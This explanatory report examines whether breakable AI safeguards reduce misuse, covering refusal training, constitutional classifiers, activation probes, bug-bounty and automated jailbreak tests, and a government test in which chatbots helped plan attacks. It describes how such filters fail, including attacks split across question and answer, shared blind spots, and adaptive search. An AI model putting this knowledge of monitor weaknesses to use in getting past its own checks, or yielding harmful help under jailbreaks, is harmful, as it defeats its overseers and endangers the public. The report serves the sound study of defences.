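# Do AI safeguards reduce misuse if they can still be broken?

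## What are AI safeguards, and what would count as a meaningful reduction in misuse?

AI safeguards are the measures developers use to keep their models from helping people do harm. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text and answers requests written in ordinary language. The ability that lets it explain chemistry or fix a computer program can also help someone plan a crime. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, run automated filters on questions and answers, monitor accounts and ban certain users.

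People have been finding ways past AI safeguards since the first chatbots reached the public. The British government's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a reusable way around the safeguards of every system it tested. On some models, finding one now takes experts far longer than it once did. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much protection such imperfect safeguards give.

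### The basic terms

Misuse means using a model to cause harm on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides malicious use into criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It treats malfunctions, which nobody intends, separately. For example, if a maths textbook publisher offers a chatbot that gives hints but must never reveal the answer key, a student who extracts the answers and hands them in as homework is misusing the chatbot.

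A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent this. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines safeguards fairly narrowly, as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also includes identity checks, account bans, reports to the police and cash rewards for people who disclose weaknesses. The publisher might train its chatbot to decline requests for answers, add a filter that catches any reply matching the key, and suspend students who keep asking.

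A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards were meant to block. If a student finds a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the answer to question 7, that wording is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most of the forbidden requests in a whole category, as if one wording got the student nearly every answer in the book. Researchers define the term differently. The testing organisation FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), applies it to an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, while Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as those a person would get from the model with no restrictions. The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and someone who gets help with only one of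 them still has to manage the rest alone.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools and information available to them. For the student, it is the difference between the homework they could produce with the chatbot and what they could produce with a calculator, a library and a clever friend. Marginal risk applies the same idea to society. It is the risk that a model or a jailbreak adds beyond what would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure it against the technologies that existed before. If somebody has already posted the answer key on a public website, a chatbot whose safeguards fail to withhold it adds almost no marginal risk.

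Both quantities depend on a baseline that changes over time. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrated this in 2026 in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. Its example was a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the rating falls to zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adopted the same principle in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's framework gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if existing models or tools could already do the job. The Forum adds that developers should still deal with such jailbreaks through their ordinary procedures.

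### The first jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks users were trying to get around its refusals. They called this "jailbreaking", a term borrowed from mobile phones. Vice compared it to unlocking an iPhone to run apps that Apple had not approved. The best-known early prompt was called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Neowin, citing CNBC, traced it to a group of Reddit users in December 2022. Using it took no technical knowledge, because a person only had to copy a block of text from a forum and paste it into the chat window.

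For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. When the researchers tested the collection on six models, the five most effective prompts succeeded about 95 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The oldest of those five had been online for over 240 days.

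*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced this weakness to training. It argued that developers had trained models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so a prompt could make the two aims conflict. It also argued that refusal training covered a much narrower range of situations than the models could handle. When refusal failed, there was little other protection. The three separate filters that Shen and colleagues tested lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by only about nine, three and two percentage points. After OpenAI responded, about 71 percent of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tried on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT worked less than a tenth of the time.

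These figures don't measure danger, because a success rate counts every forbidden answer equally. Vice described users who got the chatbot to swear, repeat slurs and endorse conspiracy theories. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded most often for political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. OpenAI's rules forbade all of these, but a chatbot that drafts a lobbying letter is much less dangerous than one that helps to build a weapon.

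### Unbreakable, harder to break, or less harmful

People arguing about safeguards often confuse three claims. The first is that nobody can break the safeguard. The second is that it makes misuse take more time, money or skill. The third is that it reduces the harm people actually do.

One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can be broken, and the AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every system it tested. Later models have not entirely changed this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, according to a public tracker from the startup Gray Swan, protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A failed attack shows only that the methods the testers tried did not work in the time they had.

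Safeguards can make misuse harder to varying degrees, and testers can measure how much by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's protections. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, compares a model's answers to plain harmful requests with its answers after testers have altered those requests to get past the safeguards. Other tests record how many hours an expert needs to get past them. But the difficulty of a bypass depends on the model and the tester, and doesn't directly measure misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red-teaming can quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

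The MLCommons benchmark defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harmful outcome and its severity. Estimating how much safeguards reduce risk requires comparing three situations. Let R₀ be the harm people would do if the model did not exist, R₁ the harm they would do with an unprotected model, and R₂ the harm they would do with the protected one. The harm the safeguards prevent is R₁ − R₂. The marginal risk that remains is R₂ − R₀, which Clymer and colleagues propose that developers estimate and keep below a fixed threshold.

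Suppose 10 students in a class of 100 copied their homework before a maths chatbot was available. An unprotected chatbot would raise that number to 50, but one with safeguards would raise it only to 20, including some students who broke the safeguards. The safeguards therefore prevent 30 of the 40 extra cases even though they can be broken. Now suppose 48 students were already copying from an answer key on a public website. An unprotected chatbot would raise the number to 50, and safeguards might lower it to 49. The chatbot is as hard to jailbreak as in the first example, but its safeguards prevent one case of copying instead of 30.

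Whether safeguards reduce misuse therefore depends only on the claim about harm. A safeguard that can be broken can still prevent most of the harm a model would otherwise add, but if people have another route to that harm, even a strong safeguard may prevent hardly any of it. A reduction is meaningful if R₁ − R₂ is a large part of the harm the model would have added, or if the harm prevented is so grave that even a small fall in its likelihood matters. No one can observe R₁ for a model that was never released without safeguards, so every figure for it is an estimate.

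A successful jailbreak may also lead to no harm. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because counting answered requests doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft similarly advises judging the severity of incidents at companies by their consequences, such as access to private data, rather than by the jailbreak technique.

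### Who the misusers are

A barrier's effect depends on who is trying to get past it. The literature has no standard way to classify would-be misusers, but differences in persistence, skill and money suggest three groups.

Casual misusers act on curiosity, a grudge or a passing opportunity. They will type a harmful request, and perhaps paste in a prompt that someone else wrote, but they will not spend days trying to get past the safeguards.

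Motivated but unskilled misusers will work toward a specific aim but lack the expertise to achieve it alone. One example is the "novice" in Clymer and colleagues' risk estimates, an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A model could make the greatest difference to such a person because it might supply the knowledge they are missing.

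Skilled and well-resourced misusers include organised criminal groups and state hacking units. They have their own experts, can pay for equipment and can pursue several approaches at once. A model may save them time, but they could do much of the work without it.

Anthropic grades expertise in the harmful field, such as hacking, separately from expertise in handling language models, and a person may have one without the other. An experienced biologist, for example, may be bad at jailbreaking. But when a skilled person publishes a jailbreak, casual users can copy it, as happened with ChatGPT in early 2023. Anthropic's scale therefore considers how easily others can obtain a jailbreak as well as what it can do.

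### The two main positions

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities, but that sophisticated actors can circumvent them and their overall effectiveness remains uncertain. It also noted significant disagreement about whether current approaches are enough.

People who hold that partial barriers still prevent harm argue that the effort of getting past safeguards makes some people give up and keeps others from trying. Clymer and colleagues point out that the effort of jailbreaking a model may exceed the time a successful answer would save. The developer can also log attempts, suspend the account, and fix the weakness before many others find it. On this view, a safeguard only has to hold until most of the people who would do harm run out of patience or means. Its defenders do not claim that every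 safeguard belongs in the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to critics of model-level protection, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful.

The opposing position is that the people who matter most get around safeguards. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because they can turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify outside the developer's control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), arguing that much misuse requires no jailbreak at all. A fraudulent email can have the same wording as an ordinary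 one, with the malicious content on a linked page that the model never sees. A model that refused to help with any such message would have to refuse to write emails. They conclude that the main defences should be placed where attackers use the output, as spam filters are. Neither work dismisses safeguards altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that the threat of suspension or prosecution might deter some users of models that companies host themselves, and Rescorla calls the guardrails on such models "modestly effective". He thinks that, at best, they push well-funded attackers towards open-weight models, where attackers must supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results than the leading systems give.

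## How do current safeguards stop a dangerous request?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to purify a chemical that the law restricts because people can make weapons from it. On a well-defended model, the request has to get past a filter on the question, the model's training to refuse, and a filter on the answer. If the person gets an answer anyway, the developer's staff may later notice a pattern in the person's activity and close the account. Each layer works with different information, so each misses different things.

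### The layers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model can consider everything the user has said in the conversation when deciding whether to refuse. Jailbreaks target this training more directly than any other safeguard, and it has gaps. Anthropic (2026) gave its recent models 61 hacking-related requests that broke its rules, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times without the extra filters its products use. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81 percent of them. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, refused 84.3 percent, up from 66.6 percent for its predecessor.

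The next layer is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller system that reads a request or a response and blocks it if it looks harmful. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the user sees any answer. It would probably catch a plain question about purifying a known weapons ingredient, but it may miss a question that looks like ordinary chemistry and becomes dangerous only once the model answers it in detail.

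An output classifier covers that gap by checking the answer as the model writes it. It can stop the answer partway, but the user may already have read some of it. In Anthropic's first design, the classifier checked the answer without the question, so an answer that looked harmless on its own could pass.

Classifiers also cover only the subjects a developer chooses. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber harms that the model's classifiers should and should not block. The company also decides how much of each subject to restrict. It gives Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, and the broader safeguards restrict some research with legitimate uses.

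Later review compares many conversations. One question about purification could come from a student, but thirty questions over two weeks that follow the steps of a weapons process are more suspicious. The weakness of later review is that the model has already answered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The report can cover only operations that somebody noticed.

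Account suspension ends a person's access through that account, but they keep whatever they have learned and may open another account or switch to another company's model. Companies can also suspend people by mistake. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3 percent of the number of appeals. This doesn't give the true error rate, since some people banned by mistake may never have appealed, and Anthropic judged the appeals itself.

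Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan also lists measures that support these layers: access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a procedure for responding quickly to new ones. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists the same measures, along with security for the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

### Filters that learn from written rules

The early filters that Shen and colleagues tested did little to stop jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method behind Anthropic's much stronger ones. A filter learns from labelled examples, and in this method language models write most of them:

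1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that says which content to allow and which to block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
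3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. The researchers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. They add a pool of ordinary harmless material so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.

If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples to accumulate.

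A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate rises above a fixed threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. In real use, a single high estimate ends the answer for good, so during training the researchers gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest one reached so far.

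### Tests of the first version

Anthropic began with a very strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Of those invited, 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, but it relied partly on participants' own accounts of their time and may be too high.

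None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine reports answered more than six to that standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports combined. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate that Sharma and colleagues called impractical.

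The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of layers. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no refusal training and 14 percent against the normal model. Adding the input classifier lowered the figure to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier too lowered it to 0.5 percent. Even the model with no refusal training often failed to give the forbidden information, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters.

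For everyday use, Anthropic built a second version with smaller classifiers and a new set of rules about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports an automated test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing power.

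The contest and the automated test therefore support different claims. In the contest, people spent two months attacking a system that was too strict to sell. The more practical version was tested only against attacks that software had generated in advance, so the attacks could not adapt to it.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, anyone could spend a week trying to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

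Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker could have kept trying after seven days.

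### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first design used one classifier to read the question and another to read the answer. An attacker could therefore spread the harmful meaning across the question and answer so that neither looked dangerous alone. Anthropic found that some of these attacks lowered the model's score on a test of doctoral-level science from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent. Others lowered it less, so the loss of quality was not a dependable protection.

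In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the pair.

To reduce the compute required, the researchers split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes about 10 percent of them to a more accurate one that uses more. The first classifier can flag exchanges on weak evidence, because a false alarm leads only to a second check that the user never notices.

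The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, a linear probe. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values the probe learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged.

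A probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. The probe blocked jailbreaks almost as well as the separate classifier that now forms the second stage, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

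In the production system Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to the second stage. For those exchanges, the system combines the raw scores of the probe and the classifier, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In the paper's results below, compute means the extra computing power the classifiers need, as a percentage of what the first design needs.

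| Version | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost, with Anthropic estimating that the production version would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 classifiers. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. When the researchers ran the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073 percent of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The production version refuses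 slightly more queries than either of the intermediate versions.

This paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

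A single discovery isn't enough to estimate a rate reliably. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at the two-stage cascade's rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would find one or none almost half the time. At the 2025 design's rate, that would happen about 12 percent of the time. The production version is therefore probably stronger than the 2025 design, but its apparent advantage over the cascade could easily be due to chance. The test conditions also changed between versions. For the last two, Anthropic gave testers sample questions and scoring guides and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but it also replaced four of the eight target questions.

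The failure to find a universal jailbreak in the production version is weaker evidence than it first appears. Participants in the reward programme also found none in the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A similar programme could have missed one in the production version.

All these results come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, chose the questions, paid the participants and used language models to grade the answers. It has published several findings that count against its system, including the universal jailbreak in the demonstration, but independent tests are a better guide to how well the safeguards resist attackers the company did not recruit.

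### Defence in depth

No single layer here is reliable enough to work alone. Engineers call the practice of stacking imperfect protections defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. How well this works depends on whether the holes line up. For two layers, A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

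Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, B catches 90 percent of what gets past A, and only 1 percent of requests get through both. If they always fail on the same requests, B catches nothing that A missed, and 10 percent get through, the same as with one layer. If B misses half of the requests that A missed, 5 percent get through.

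The second term in the formula therefore matters more than a layer's score on its own. The replayed contest prompts provide an estimate of it. Of the prompts that got past refusal training, about one in seven also got past the input classifier, and about a quarter of those also got past the output classifier.

Two filters are likely to share blind spots if developers build them from similar models and train them on the same examples. Using a linear probe as one of the filters helps reduce this overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared how filters scored the same jailbreak attempts and found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers and used less compute.

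A persistent attacker can still undo some of this benefit. Miss rates are measured on a fixed set of prompts, but someone who keeps trying can search for the rare wording that passes every layer. Later review can also depend on the earlier filters. If staff investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger a classifier, they will notice people who fail many times before they succeed, but they may never look at someone whose first attempt passes unflagged.

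Ordinary mistakes can disable a layer. In the 2025 contest, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had kept sending text to the user after the output classifier flagged it. A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. In the two-layer example, switching off one filter would raise the share of dangerous requests that get through from 1 percent to 10 percent.

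### How OpenAI's design compares

OpenAI uses a similar two-stage filter, according to Cunningham and colleagues' description of its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The first stage identifies the topic of a conversation. If the conversation concerns biology, for example, a classifier that uses more computing power examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. Filtering by topic sends many innocent biology questions to the second stage. This takes extra computing power but need not cause more refusals.

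OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which the company rates as its first model with critical hacking abilities. The safeguards combine refusal training, classifiers, later detection of misuse and action against misusers. OpenAI had already added classifiers that use the model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do, with GPT-5.6. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests and monitors activity across conversations. It initially limits the most advanced security work to a small group of testers.

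OpenAI put much of its new effort into refusal training. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra's figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 4.4 percent, because the companies used different prompts on different subjects and may have tested different layers. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model without the classifiers that protect it in real use. It also notes that attackers wrote the prompts in the fixed test set to defeat earlier models, which partly explains why those models scored lower.

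The system card also includes a stricter test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. A high refusal rate on single requests is therefore a poor guide to how long a model would resist repeated attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

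## How much harder have jailbreaks become?

Much of the evidence so far comes from companies that tested their own models, but outside testers have also attacked these companies' models and recorded how many hours or dollars they needed to break the safeguards. Their results seem to conflict. In July 2026, researchers tried 1,500 attacks on each of two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak for either. That spring, US government investigators had gotten Claude and ChatGPT to help plan an attack in less than 12 hours each.

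### Expert time

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports how long the Institute's specialists took to defeat safeguards. The specialists worked with leading AI companies, posed as attackers, and found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The expert time needed to jailbreak a leading model rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. On the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and the attack had a 98 percent success rate on forbidden requests about biology. On the newer model, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack, which had an 89 percent success rate.

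The comparison covers one subject and one pair of models, which the Institute doesn't name. The two times also measure different work, because the 10 minutes were spent applying an attack someone else had discovered, while the seven hours included discovering a new one. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack, but not to copy a published one.

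In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Xander Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because attackers improve too. Davies said his team had answered each advance in safeguards with more sophisticated attacks. An hour of the team's work probably achieved more at the end of the six months than at the start, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much the safeguards improved. Davies still thought developers were a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

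### Differences between models and subjects

The AI Security Institute also found large gaps between models available at about the same time. For biological misuse, a universal jailbreak took about 30 minutes on one company's recent model and about five hours on another's. Open-weight models took 20 minutes to break, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. The gap was larger still within a single model, where a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of misuse. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the improvement over six months.

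Davies thinks this unevenness is why outsiders struggle to tell whether jailbreaking is getting harder. A company publishes test results in which its new model looks very robust, and soon afterwards people post toxic answers they got it to produce. The company may have tested biological requests, where it spent most of its effort, while the people online tried something else.

The Institute's researchers attribute most of the variation to how much work companies put into building and testing defences, and to which systems they choose to protect best. Some people had expected models to become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable, because a more capable model might recognise attempts to misuse it. The Institute checked this using data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked models from several companies. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a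 standard test of capability, with the success rate of a selection of the contest's attacks on that model.

Capability and robustness were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better. The contest covered many kinds of harmful request, and Davies described GPQA as a flawed measure of capability, so the relationship could still be stronger in a particular subject. But the weak overall relationship makes it unlikely that greater capability produced most of the 40-fold rise, which followed new layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

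### An automated search for jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) measured robustness in dollars. It compared the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They then built 1,500 attacks by combining methods that mostly came from public sources. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, so none changed in response to the model's answers.

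The researchers tested the attacks in stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. To count as a universal jailbreak in a domain, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75 percent of all 72 requests.

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the 500 expert attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The researchers found none on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On Grok and Gemini, random and expert attacks worked best in mostly the same domains. The expert's choices exploited the same weak points more effectively but did not reveal new ones, which suggests that companies could find many of these weak points themselves with a cheap automated search.

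Timm and colleagues used the random attacks to estimate what someone with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. If the attacker would accept a jailbreak in any of the five domains, the estimated cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the cost for each domain. "Over $14,200" means the random search found no universal jailbreak.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
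|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a jailbreak costs. They are based on an attacker who gives each attack a quick trial and discards the weak ones. Someone who tested every attack thoroughly would pay $719 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5 instead of $102. The order of the models stayed the same under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

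Biology was the exception on the two weaker models. The expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI had apparently strengthened protection in biology and left the other domains much as they were.

However, the grading may exaggerate how well biology is protected. An automated system judged whether each attack had worked. When the researchers checked it against 600 responses that people had labelled, it rarely counted a failure as a success, but it missed about 24 percent of successes overall and 33 percent in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, an attack that always worked would score only about 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. The error rate probably varies between attacks, because the search still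 found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the system missed 27 percent of successes. Even so, the zeros for biology on Grok and Gemini are weaker evidence than they appear.

The zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are better supported. The 600 responses included a random sample of 200 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in that sample after a second review.

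### What a failed search can prove

A search that finds nothing can still yield a minimum cost. Let p be the share of all the attacks FAR.AI's software could build that would be universal jailbreaks for a given model and domain. If the software picks 1,000 attacks at random, then

P(all 1,000 fail) = (1 − p)^1000

If 1 percent of attacks worked, the chance that all 1,000 would fail would be less than 1 in 20,000. If 0.3 percent worked, that chance would be about 5 percent. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3 attacks in 1,000 work.

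If 3 in 1,000 attacks work, someone who picks them at random will try about 333 on average before finding one that does. Multiplying this number by the cost of each test gives the minimum the attacker should expect to spend. If each test cost $40, that would be at least $13,300. FAR.AI calculated its figure of $14,200 from its own prices and assumptions. It is an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If no attack in the collection works, spending more on testing them won't produce a jailbreak.

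The minimum depends on how long the researchers searched. If they had stopped after 100 failures, they could have ruled out only values of p above about 3 percent, and the minimum would have been about a tenth as high. This is why every failed search in the table has the same figure, and why we can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI claims that costs vary more than a hundredfold, comparing the minimum with the cost for Grok 4.5. The minimum is about 245 times that cost and about 51 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the true gaps could be much larger.

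The calculation also allows for many working attacks. FAR.AI's methods can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000. The calculation applies only to someone who picks fixed attacks at random. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them on this scale would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

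For this reason, the researchers present their test as a minimum. Under their Minimal Standard for Safeguards, companies should deploy reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use and have publicly described, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks or in other subjects. The researchers credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

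### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested what people could get from ordinary chatbots. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

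GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four chatbots tested supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. In every test, the investigators triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, then got past them using common methods. GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

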